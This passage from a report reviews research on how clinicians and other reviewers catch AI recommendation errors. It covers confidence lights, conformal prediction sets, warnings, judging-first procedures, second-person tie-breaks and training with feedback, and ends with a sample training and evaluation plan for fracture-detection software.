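Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with training in AI six written cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that the doctors could consult if they wished. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had put there. (An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had examined whether wrong advice harms such doctors' performance.)

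The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light. Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in then scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors who saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. Lahore University of Management Sciences lists them in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also given the advice. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

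The light was therefore in effect a second opinion, mostly from other models. The trial is better evidence for getting a second opinion than for displaying a model's own confidence. The same doctors saw both the light and the accuracy figure, so the trial also can't separate their effects.

The 7.6-point gain was in a score that covered the alternatives each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The score combined cases with right and wrong advice, so the gain is not a rise in the hit rate. Doctors could have gained by rejecting more of the wrong advice, by making better use of the right advice, or both.

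The errors may also have been unusually easy for the rating models to detect. The researchers inserted them, so GPT-5.1 was rating altered advice rather than its own mistakes. When a language model makes a mistake on its own, other models trained on similar text may well make the same one, and the light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis.

Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, which makes any warning light look more reliable than it would if the model were wrong less often. Suppose the light turns red on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial's mix of cases, eight out of nine red lights would be justified. If the model were wrong on only 5% of cases, 1,000 cases would produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false ones. Doctors who find that seven in ten red lights are false may start to ignore them. They may also miss the ten wrong recommendations without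 a red light, because they assume there is nothing to check.

### Prediction sets

A *prediction set* replaces the single answer with a list that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The list gets longer when the model is less certain, so its length is also an uncertainty display. (A fixed list, such as the model's top two answers, doesn't vary in this way.)

The usual way to build the list is *conformal prediction*, which Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe. For a 90% target, the steps are:

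1. Collect some cases with known answers, called the calibration set, and run the model on them.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these results fall below. With n cases, it is the result ranked 0.9 × (n + 1) from the bottom, rounded up.
4. For a new case, do the same subtraction for every possible answer, and list those that fall below the cut-off.

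If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every answer that the model rates as more than 15% likely. For a skin lesion that the model rates 55% melanoma, 30% harmless mole and 10% wart, the list contains melanoma and harmless mole.

This works with any model, provided new cases come from the same mix as the calibration set. The guarantee can fail if the scanner changes or the patients come from a different group.

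The 90% is also only an average. If the list contains the right answer in 95% of 900 easy cases and 45% of 100 hard ones, it meets the target overall but omits the right answer in more than half of the hard cases, where the reviewer most needs help.

The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may also encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few cases. But the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected. With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, there is about a one-in-12 chance that the hospital's lists will contain the right answer less than 80% of the time. With 999 cases, that chance is practically zero.

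#### Whether the lists help people

Cresswell and colleagues had 450 people do one of three tasks: name objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, identify the emotion in online comments, or classify names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a prediction set, which varied in length but was as likely as the top three to contain the right answer. In every task, people with prediction sets were more accurate than people with the top three. On emotions, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with the top three. The sets did not consistently save time.

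The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer, so people seem to have gained mainly by following the model when it was confident, rather than by catching its mistakes. In two of the three tasks, people with prediction sets were still less accurate than the model's top answer alone. On the kinds of object the model recognised poorly, people with prediction sets tended to be less accurate than people with no help.

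*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared prediction sets, which can list several possible answers, with a single answer and a confidence score. The comparison is useful because most reviewers see only one recommendation. In the study, 600 people labelled images, choosing from 1,000 categories. On easy images that the researchers had distorted, people were right 89.6% of the time with the single answer and 79.5% with the sets. On hard distorted images, the sets worked best.

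On hard images without distortion, people were right 74.2% of the time with shorter lists of labels but 52.8% with longer ones. When people with a list chose a wrong label for an undistorted image, the right one was on their list 60% of the time. People who saw only one answer were more likely to rely on their own judgement when that answer was wrong, perhaps because a single bad answer is easier to recognise than a list of plausible ones.

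Whether a long list does harm probably depends on the reviewer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated two kinds of user. One could verify each option and only needed the list to include the right answer, while the other guessed from the list and did worse as it grew. A dermatologist may be closer to the first and a trainee to the second. Even a skilled reviewer has to work out how to use the list, since it doesn't show how likely each option is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no clearly defined best way to do this.

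Prediction sets may be most useful when they show which test to do next. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which classified cancers, the set contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. For one breast cancer, the options in the set differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which suggested testing for it before treating the patient. A reviewer would have had a chance to correct the errors in that 79.7%, but the study didn't involve any doctors, so it doesn't show how many they would have corrected.

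### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence that they help is weak. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people acted as doctors and classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which accounted for ten of the 60. The participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

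In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples the AI got wrong.

| What participants learned | Errors on those samples |
|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% |
| 80% are correct | 20% |
| Nothing | 29% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to stress the AI's risk of error than its accuracy. The averages fit that conclusion, but the difference between the two framings could easily be due to chance. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no accuracy information, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. The warning didn't seem to make people reject good advice, since the groups did about equally well when the AI was right.

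Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was not enough to stop participants from relying on its mistakes. Those who had learned nothing about its accuracy later estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice more often than the other participants.

The other two experiments tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In the second, with 198 people, those who saw the warning made errors on about 17% of the samples where the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. In the third, with 243 people, the figures were 32% and 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who classified the same samples without the AI made errors on 4%.

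The warning may have reduced errors after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had seen the warning went on to make errors on 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant either.

These errors should have been easy to catch, because anyone could see which colour was more common. A warning may be worth including, but an organisation shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

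### Judging first, waiting and asking

A *cognitive forcing function* is a change to the procedure that makes people think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. An AI that was right on 75% of the meals gave advice with an explanation. The three forcing functions required people to decide before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

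The procedures reduced over-reliance but did not raise overall accuracy:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People under the forcing procedures still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people without an AI. They also seem to have benefited less from good advice. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, they found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. If so, the procedures worked partly by making people less willing to accept any advice.

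The experiment found no significant differences between the three procedures, so it doesn't show which is best. Some people who saw the advice immediately also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure, and they did no better than those with only an explanation.

The workers found the systems with forcing procedures more complex, and they tended to dislike and distrust the designs with which they caught more errors. An organisation that chooses software by staff preference may therefore pick the version with which staff miss more errors. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly got better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, but the improvement among the others could have been due to chance.

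#### The cost of judging first

Recording an answer first protects the reviewer's independent view, even when that view is wrong. In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. Their final answers were right only about half the time, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

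A trial found no clear benefit from having doctors give their own answer before seeing an AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Both groups scored higher than doctors without AI, who scored 75%.

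The researchers didn't plant any errors, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so the trial favoured whichever procedure led doctors to defer more. It doesn't show which procedure is safer when the AI is wrong. Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first took about 90 seconds longer per case.

In the same trial, doctors who judged the case first pasted their answers into the system, and the AI's analysis then shifted towards those answers. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the doctor's answer out of the model's input, as well as hiding the model's answer from the doctor.

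#### Delays and advice on request

A delay is easy to add, but it adds a lot to the reviewer's time when cases are short. Thirty seconds on each of 100 mammograms adds 50 minutes, and would more than double the time Taib's readers typically spent on an unmarked mammogram. A reviewer can also spend the delay looking at something other than the case.

Advice on request saves time when reviewers don't need help, but it relies on them to know when they do. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to underuse AI advice, so the reviewers who most need advice may not ask for it. Those who do ask may become less aware of their mistakes. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy among people who had requested advice, though this may partly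 reflect who chose to ask.

### Calling a second person

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the model's answer must still decide whether to abandon their own. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose removing that decision with a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and a model judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the model's answer breaks the tie.

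Suppose again that the model is right on 90% of cases, each person on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The final decision is right in 92.8% of cases:

- 72% in which the first person and the model are both right;
- 14.4% in which the first person is wrong, but the model and the second person are right;
- 6.4% in which the model is wrong, but both people are right.

A single reviewer who judges first and then sees the advice may do much worse. Across ten existing experimental datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. If keeping their own answer counts as an override, their hit rate was 80% and their false-alarm rate 66%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4 on the disputed cases. With those rates, the reviewer in the example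 would be right 84.5% of the time, less often than the model alone.

Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 recorded judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, to calculate what the tree would have decided. It was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. They did not test it on live cases.

However, when the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people who saw the AI's advice. The tie-breakers rejected only 47% of the wrong answers that reached them, probably because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree was right 10.4 points more often.

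In 1,000 such cases, the tree would produce about 80 more right decisions where the AI is right, and about 27 more wrong decisions where the AI is wrong. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the tree does more harm than good on these figures. A hospital that mainly wants to catch the AI's errors could therefore make its results worse by adopting the tree, even though the tree is more accurate overall.

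The tree also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It works best if that person is the stronger of the two, so a department could have junior staff judge first and call a senior colleague only when they disagree with the model. But if the first person and the model make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again.

### Comparing the options

The table sets out what each option asks of the reviewer and how it is most likely to fail.

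| Option | What it needs from the reviewer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Knowledge of how often each score is right, and a view of their own | It is high on errors the reviewer could have caught |
| Traffic light from other models | Willingness to check red cases and stay alert on green ones | The models share a mistake, or false red lights teach people to ignore it |
| Verbal hedge | A shared understanding of what each phrase means | Readers interpret it differently or overlook it in fluent text |
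| Prediction set | Enough skill to check every option on the list | Long lists hide the right answer, and hard cases may fall below the promised rate |
| General warning | The ability to see an error once they look for it | People read it and follow wrong advice anyway |
| Judging first | Skill at the task without help, and readiness to change their mind | They stick to wrong answers, or drop right ones as Pesapane's radiologists did |
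| Delay | Willingness to use the time to think | They wait without thinking, and the queue grows |
| Advice on request | Accurate judgement of when they need help | Overconfident reviewers don't ask |
| Second person on disagreement | Two people who can each do the task unaided | Both people make the model's mistake, or the first person does and nobody calls the second |

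## Which kinds of training help reviewers catch errors

Uncertainty displays and changes of procedure still depend on the reviewer's own knowledge and skill, which organisations usually try to supply through training. But "AI training" on a certificate can mean at least four things, which ought to change reviewers in different ways:

- *General instruction* tells people how models work, why they go wrong and how to check them. It should make people readier to doubt a recommendation.
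- *Experience of failure* means that the software goes wrong during practice, without notice. It should keep people searching for problems even when the software seems reliable.
- *Case feedback* gives people the right answer after each decision. It should teach them how far to trust the model and themselves.
- *Model-specific teaching* shows people which kinds of case a particular model gets wrong. It should make them override more often on those cases and less often on others.

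Model-specific teaching aims most directly at d′, while general instruction could easily shift only the criterion.

### General instruction

A short lesson may not help reviewers catch a model's errors, and may even do harm. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year high school students in Estonia eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 19 students read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with examples of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. Across both groups, students accepted wrong solutions 52.1% of the time.

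| | Brief introduction | Lesson on ChatGPT's workings and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong solutions (hit rate) | 44% | 51% |
| Rejected right solutions (false-alarm rate) | 19% | 37% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the one in the second row was statistically significant. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 for the students who had the lesson and 0.7 for the others. If a lesson had the same effects on reviewers whose model was wrong in 5% of cases, they would catch about four more errors per 1,000 cases but also reject nearly 170 more correct recommendations.

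The lesson took only about three and a half minutes longer to read than the introduction, and 36 students are too few to support firm conclusions. Some students may have rejected a solution because they wanted to try the puzzle themselves, not because they thought it was wrong. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so short lessons don't always fail.

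Reviewers also need to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. The students rejected wrong solutions 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. If a course teaches people to doubt the model but they can't do the task themselves, they will mostly replace the model's errors with their own.

A longer course that includes practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

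Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and they did not reject significantly more of the good prompts.

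Unlike the Estonian lesson, the workshop seems to have made pupils more critical without making them reject everything. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones (d′) was 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed. That would still be useful to reviewers, who must act on their doubts about a recommendation to catch an error.

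#### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Professionals with far more training can still follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

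Doctors who received recommendations with no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received a set containing planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The two groups put the best diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

These averages probably understate the harm from a wrong recommendation. The scores cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 23 points on each case where it appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

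It would be a mistake to conclude that the training was useless. Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, planned for every doctor to complete the course before the researchers divided them into groups. The trial therefore compares trained doctors who got bad advice with trained doctors who got good advice. It shows that automation bias survives 20 hours of training. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. To find out, researchers would have to give flawed and clean recommendations to both trained and untrained doctors, and see whether the gap was smaller among the trained. (The later trial of traffic-light ratings doesn't fill this hole, because its doctors had all had AI training as well.)

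### Experience of failure

Telling people that software fails seems to affect them quite differently from letting them discover it themselves. Most of the evidence comes from a group of psychologists in Berlin, who asked engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The students could always check both against tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, which they could see by clicking.

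Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), warned all 24 participants that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then failed to report two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed. The others practised with an aid that worked perfectly. In the test, the aid diagnosed nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

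| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

A warning alone left most people unprepared for a silent failure. People who had met such failures during practice also looked at more information while everything seemed normal, clicking about 19 times a minute compared with 14. The exact percentages mean little with data from only 23 people, but the wide gap in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance.

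The people who had only a warning caught up after the aid's first real failure. They apparently learned about as much from that failure as the others had from the practice session. In a hospital, the first real failure might be a missed cancer, which is a good reason to simulate failures in training.

The practice had no effect on commission errors. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory with the opposite pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when no alarm had sounded. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. By the same logic, radiologists who practise only on false marks may never learn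 to search for unmarked cancers. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the software performs.

#### A first failure and a second

Seeing an aid make wrong diagnoses appears to reduce commission errors, in which people follow its wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey told 88 students that a diagnostic aid was imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed that last diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

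In the longer session, the early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Students who had seen it looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept making correct diagnoses, but their checking didn't decline. Someone who measured only their trust could have wrongly concluded that the effect of the early failure had faded.

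Far fewer people followed the wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment than in the 2008 experiment, even without an earlier failure. One possible reason is that the researchers admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding and repairing faults without the aid, and people who know how to check a diagnosis may be more likely to do so.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six hadn't looked at all the relevant readings. Four had looked at all of them but couldn't correctly report what they had seen, a problem Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of those four said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. A log of which files a reviewer opened therefore can't prove that they checked anything, and trainees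 should have to say what they found.

#### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training could not prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on, are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still followed its second wrong diagnosis, and most of those who had practised on missed alarms accepted a wrong diagnosis later the same day. But a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% in the share of people following a wrong diagnosis would be valuable in a hospital or a bank. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that warnings do little, while experience of a particular kind of failure makes people less likely to fall for that kind again.

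Even this conclusion is tentative. The participants were students who worked for a couple of hours with an aid that failed far more often than most commercial products would. Neither paper reports how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so some of the improvement could reflect general suspicion of the aid. The experience group's extra checking makes that less likely, because checking lets a person tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one.

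### Practice with feedback on each case

In the spacecraft simulation, an alarm light stays red if someone carries out the wrong repair. Radiologists who accept a wrong recommendation get no such signal, so experience at work may teach them very little. Even people who strongly suspect the model is wrong may follow it almost as much afterwards. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* identified 3,122 occasions when a participant was nearly certain of an answer, the AI contradicted it and the participant barely moved towards the AI's answer. After adjustment for other differences, participants moved towards the AI's recommendation on the next case by only about 0.7 percentage points less than usual.

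*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people need to hear the right answer. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. The researchers then measured how often people adopted its position in the fifth.

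| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people didn't learn to distrust an assistant that had misled them four times in a row. The questions were hard, and students in a trial run got only 47% right on their own, about what they would get by guessing. Skilled reviewers may notice errors without anyone pointing them out, so the result applies best to cases at the limit of a reviewer's ability. People also relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only as evidence of its errors built up, so trainees are likely to arrive with too much trust.

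Feedback taught people how much to trust the assistant overall, but apparently not when to trust it. Jones and colleagues found little sign that the assistant was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, except among people already very confident of their answer. This kind of learning mostly shifts people's criterion for accepting the assistant's answers. It would help a reviewer who defers to a poor model, but might not help one who has to find a good model's few errors.

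#### The missing feedback in earlier experiments

People working with AI may have done poorly in many experiments partly because they lacked feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback.

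Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

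People may need to see how explanations of right and wrong answers differ before they can use them. Most experiments gave them no chance to, which could be why explanations have disappointing effects on average. The second row's estimate of 0.30 is consistent with this, but it comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

The comparison is also correlational, as Berger and colleagues stress. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, and the studies that offered it may have used easier tasks or better displays. The measure also doesn't separate hits from false alarms. In three studies with case-by-case records, people sometimes learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, which would raise the score without improving their ability to catch its errors. The reanalysis is a good reason to include feedback in training, but it can't show that feedback will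 raise the hit rate.

Practice with feedback may teach reviewers nothing if some of the explanations they practise on are wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI's decisions from its explanations in 20 cases and saw after each whether they were right. Only the group whose explanations were all correct learned to do better than chance, within the first several cases. When 85% of the explanations were correct, people's predictions stayed too close to chance to show any learning. Predicting a model's decisions is different from catching its mistakes, but trainers should still check that any explanations they use to teach how a model works are accurate.

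Training can provide feedback that the job doesn't. At a hospital, trainees can review old cases whose answers are known and get feedback in an afternoon that would otherwise take years. A bank has fewer clear answers, but it can use errors that trainees can find from the loan file alone.

### Teaching where a particular model is weak

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined feedback with lessons about one model's strengths and weaknesses. They first recorded how people did a task alone and how they used the AI's help. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, such as "uncongested highways at night", and revised the description when it found counterexamples.

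Each group of cases became a lesson:

1. The trainee judges one example, with the AI's answer on the screen.
2. The trainee learns the right answer, and so whether they and the AI were correct.
3. The trainee reads a description of the whole group, sees how accurate people and the AI are on it, browses more examples and learns whether to rely on the AI for such cases.

At the end, trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong.

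The researchers tried this on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, people said whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5. During the test, some people also saw on-screen advice about whether to rely on the AI for each case.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
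| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and trained people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They also decided faster, in about six seconds instead of eight. Everyone who used the AI had already seen a card summarizing its accuracy on several types of image, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from the card. The card showed that the AI was right on 78% of images overall, but on only 62% of those with one to four traffic lights.

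The lessons did not help people with the exam questions, most likely because people were 20 points worse than the AI on those and so had no better answer to give even when they knew where it was weak. Learning that a model performs poorly on rare cancers helps a reviewer only if they can recognise rare cancers themselves.

The on-screen advice did not reliably help on either task, and may have reduced accuracy on the exam questions. It also seemed to change how people worked. On the traffic-light task, people who had taken the lessons used a button to adopt the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases without the advice and 66.5% with it. Advice about when to trust the model is itself a recommendation, and reviewers may follow it instead of thinking about the case.

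It matters that trainees got a description of each weak area and didn't have to work it out. In a 2022 study that Mozannar and colleagues summarise, trainees had to describe the areas themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest. In the traffic light experiment, trainees who got practice and feedback but no descriptions scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than trainees who got no lessons. But the gap between this simpler course and the full one could also be due to chance.

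Other experiments had similar results. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit in work closer to supervising machinery. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning that a model becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data. Although this was only a warning, it told people which cases to worry about. None of this research shows how professionals would respond. Mozannar and colleagues also report overall accuracy but not hits and false alarms.

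### A sample training plan

Suppose a hospital is about to introduce software that looks for fractures on X-rays. A course could combine the methods above in five sessions.

| Session | What trainees do |
|---|---|
| 1. Reading alone | Judge 100 past X-rays without the software, and see the confirmed answer after each |
| 2. The model's record | Compare its accuracy with their own by body part, age of patient and type of scanner |
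| 3. Lessons | Work through one lesson for each area where the model is unusually weak or strong |
| 4. Surprise failures | Review cases in which the software fails without notice, in every way it can fail |
| 5. Realistic practice | Review a longer list in which errors are nearly as rare as at work |

For the first session, the hospital could borrow the format of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), in which people judged 100 images of blood cells. For each cell, they gave the probability that it was of a certain type, then saw feedback. After every 50 cells, they saw their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. Someone who gives a fracture a 90% probability scores 0.01 on that case if there is one and 0.81 if there isn't, so the score penalizes overconfidence heavily. Trainees who can't reach a set standard alone should stay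 in this session, because later sessions won't teach them to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

The results also provide the material for the second session. A list of areas where the trainee does better than the model is more useful than a list of the model's weak areas. Staff can make the first list without a special algorithm by sorting past cases by body part, scanner and so on, and looking for groups in which readers were right more often than the model.

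The fourth session should include missed fractures, false marks, fractures marked in the wrong place, and correct answers that look wrong. After each batch, the trainer shows reviewers what they missed and asks what they saw when they looked there.

Errors have to be common in these exercises so that trainees see enough of them, but this could leave trainees too suspicious. The trainer should tell them that errors are more common than normal, and the last session should return to normal conditions. The trainer can also reduce support over the sessions. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a trial with 480 vocational students in Chongqing. Over four weekly sessions, some of the students got steadily fewer prompts to review the evidence, consider alternatives and update their decision. Xiong filed the registry entry after the trial had ended, but it gives no results.

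#### Testing the course on both kinds of error

Researchers have tested the parts of this plan separately and mostly on students and online workers, so the hospital needs to test the whole plan on its own staff. The fairest way is to draw lots for who takes the course first. After the first group finishes, everyone takes the same test, and the staff still waiting for the course serve as the comparison group.

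Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and untrained reviewers override 50% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. The table shows two training courses that raise the first percentage by the same amount.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Course A | 65% | 10% | 1.7 | 32.5 | 95 |
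| Course B | 65% | 5% | 2.0 | 32.5 | 47.5 |

Course A has taught reviewers little except to object more often, while Course B has made them better at the job.

The hospital needs about 170 decisions on wrong recommendations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 65%. It needs about 435 decisions on correct recommendations from each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 10%. Nine reviewers per group could supply these if each judged 20 wrong and 50 correct recommendations, though more reviewers would be better.

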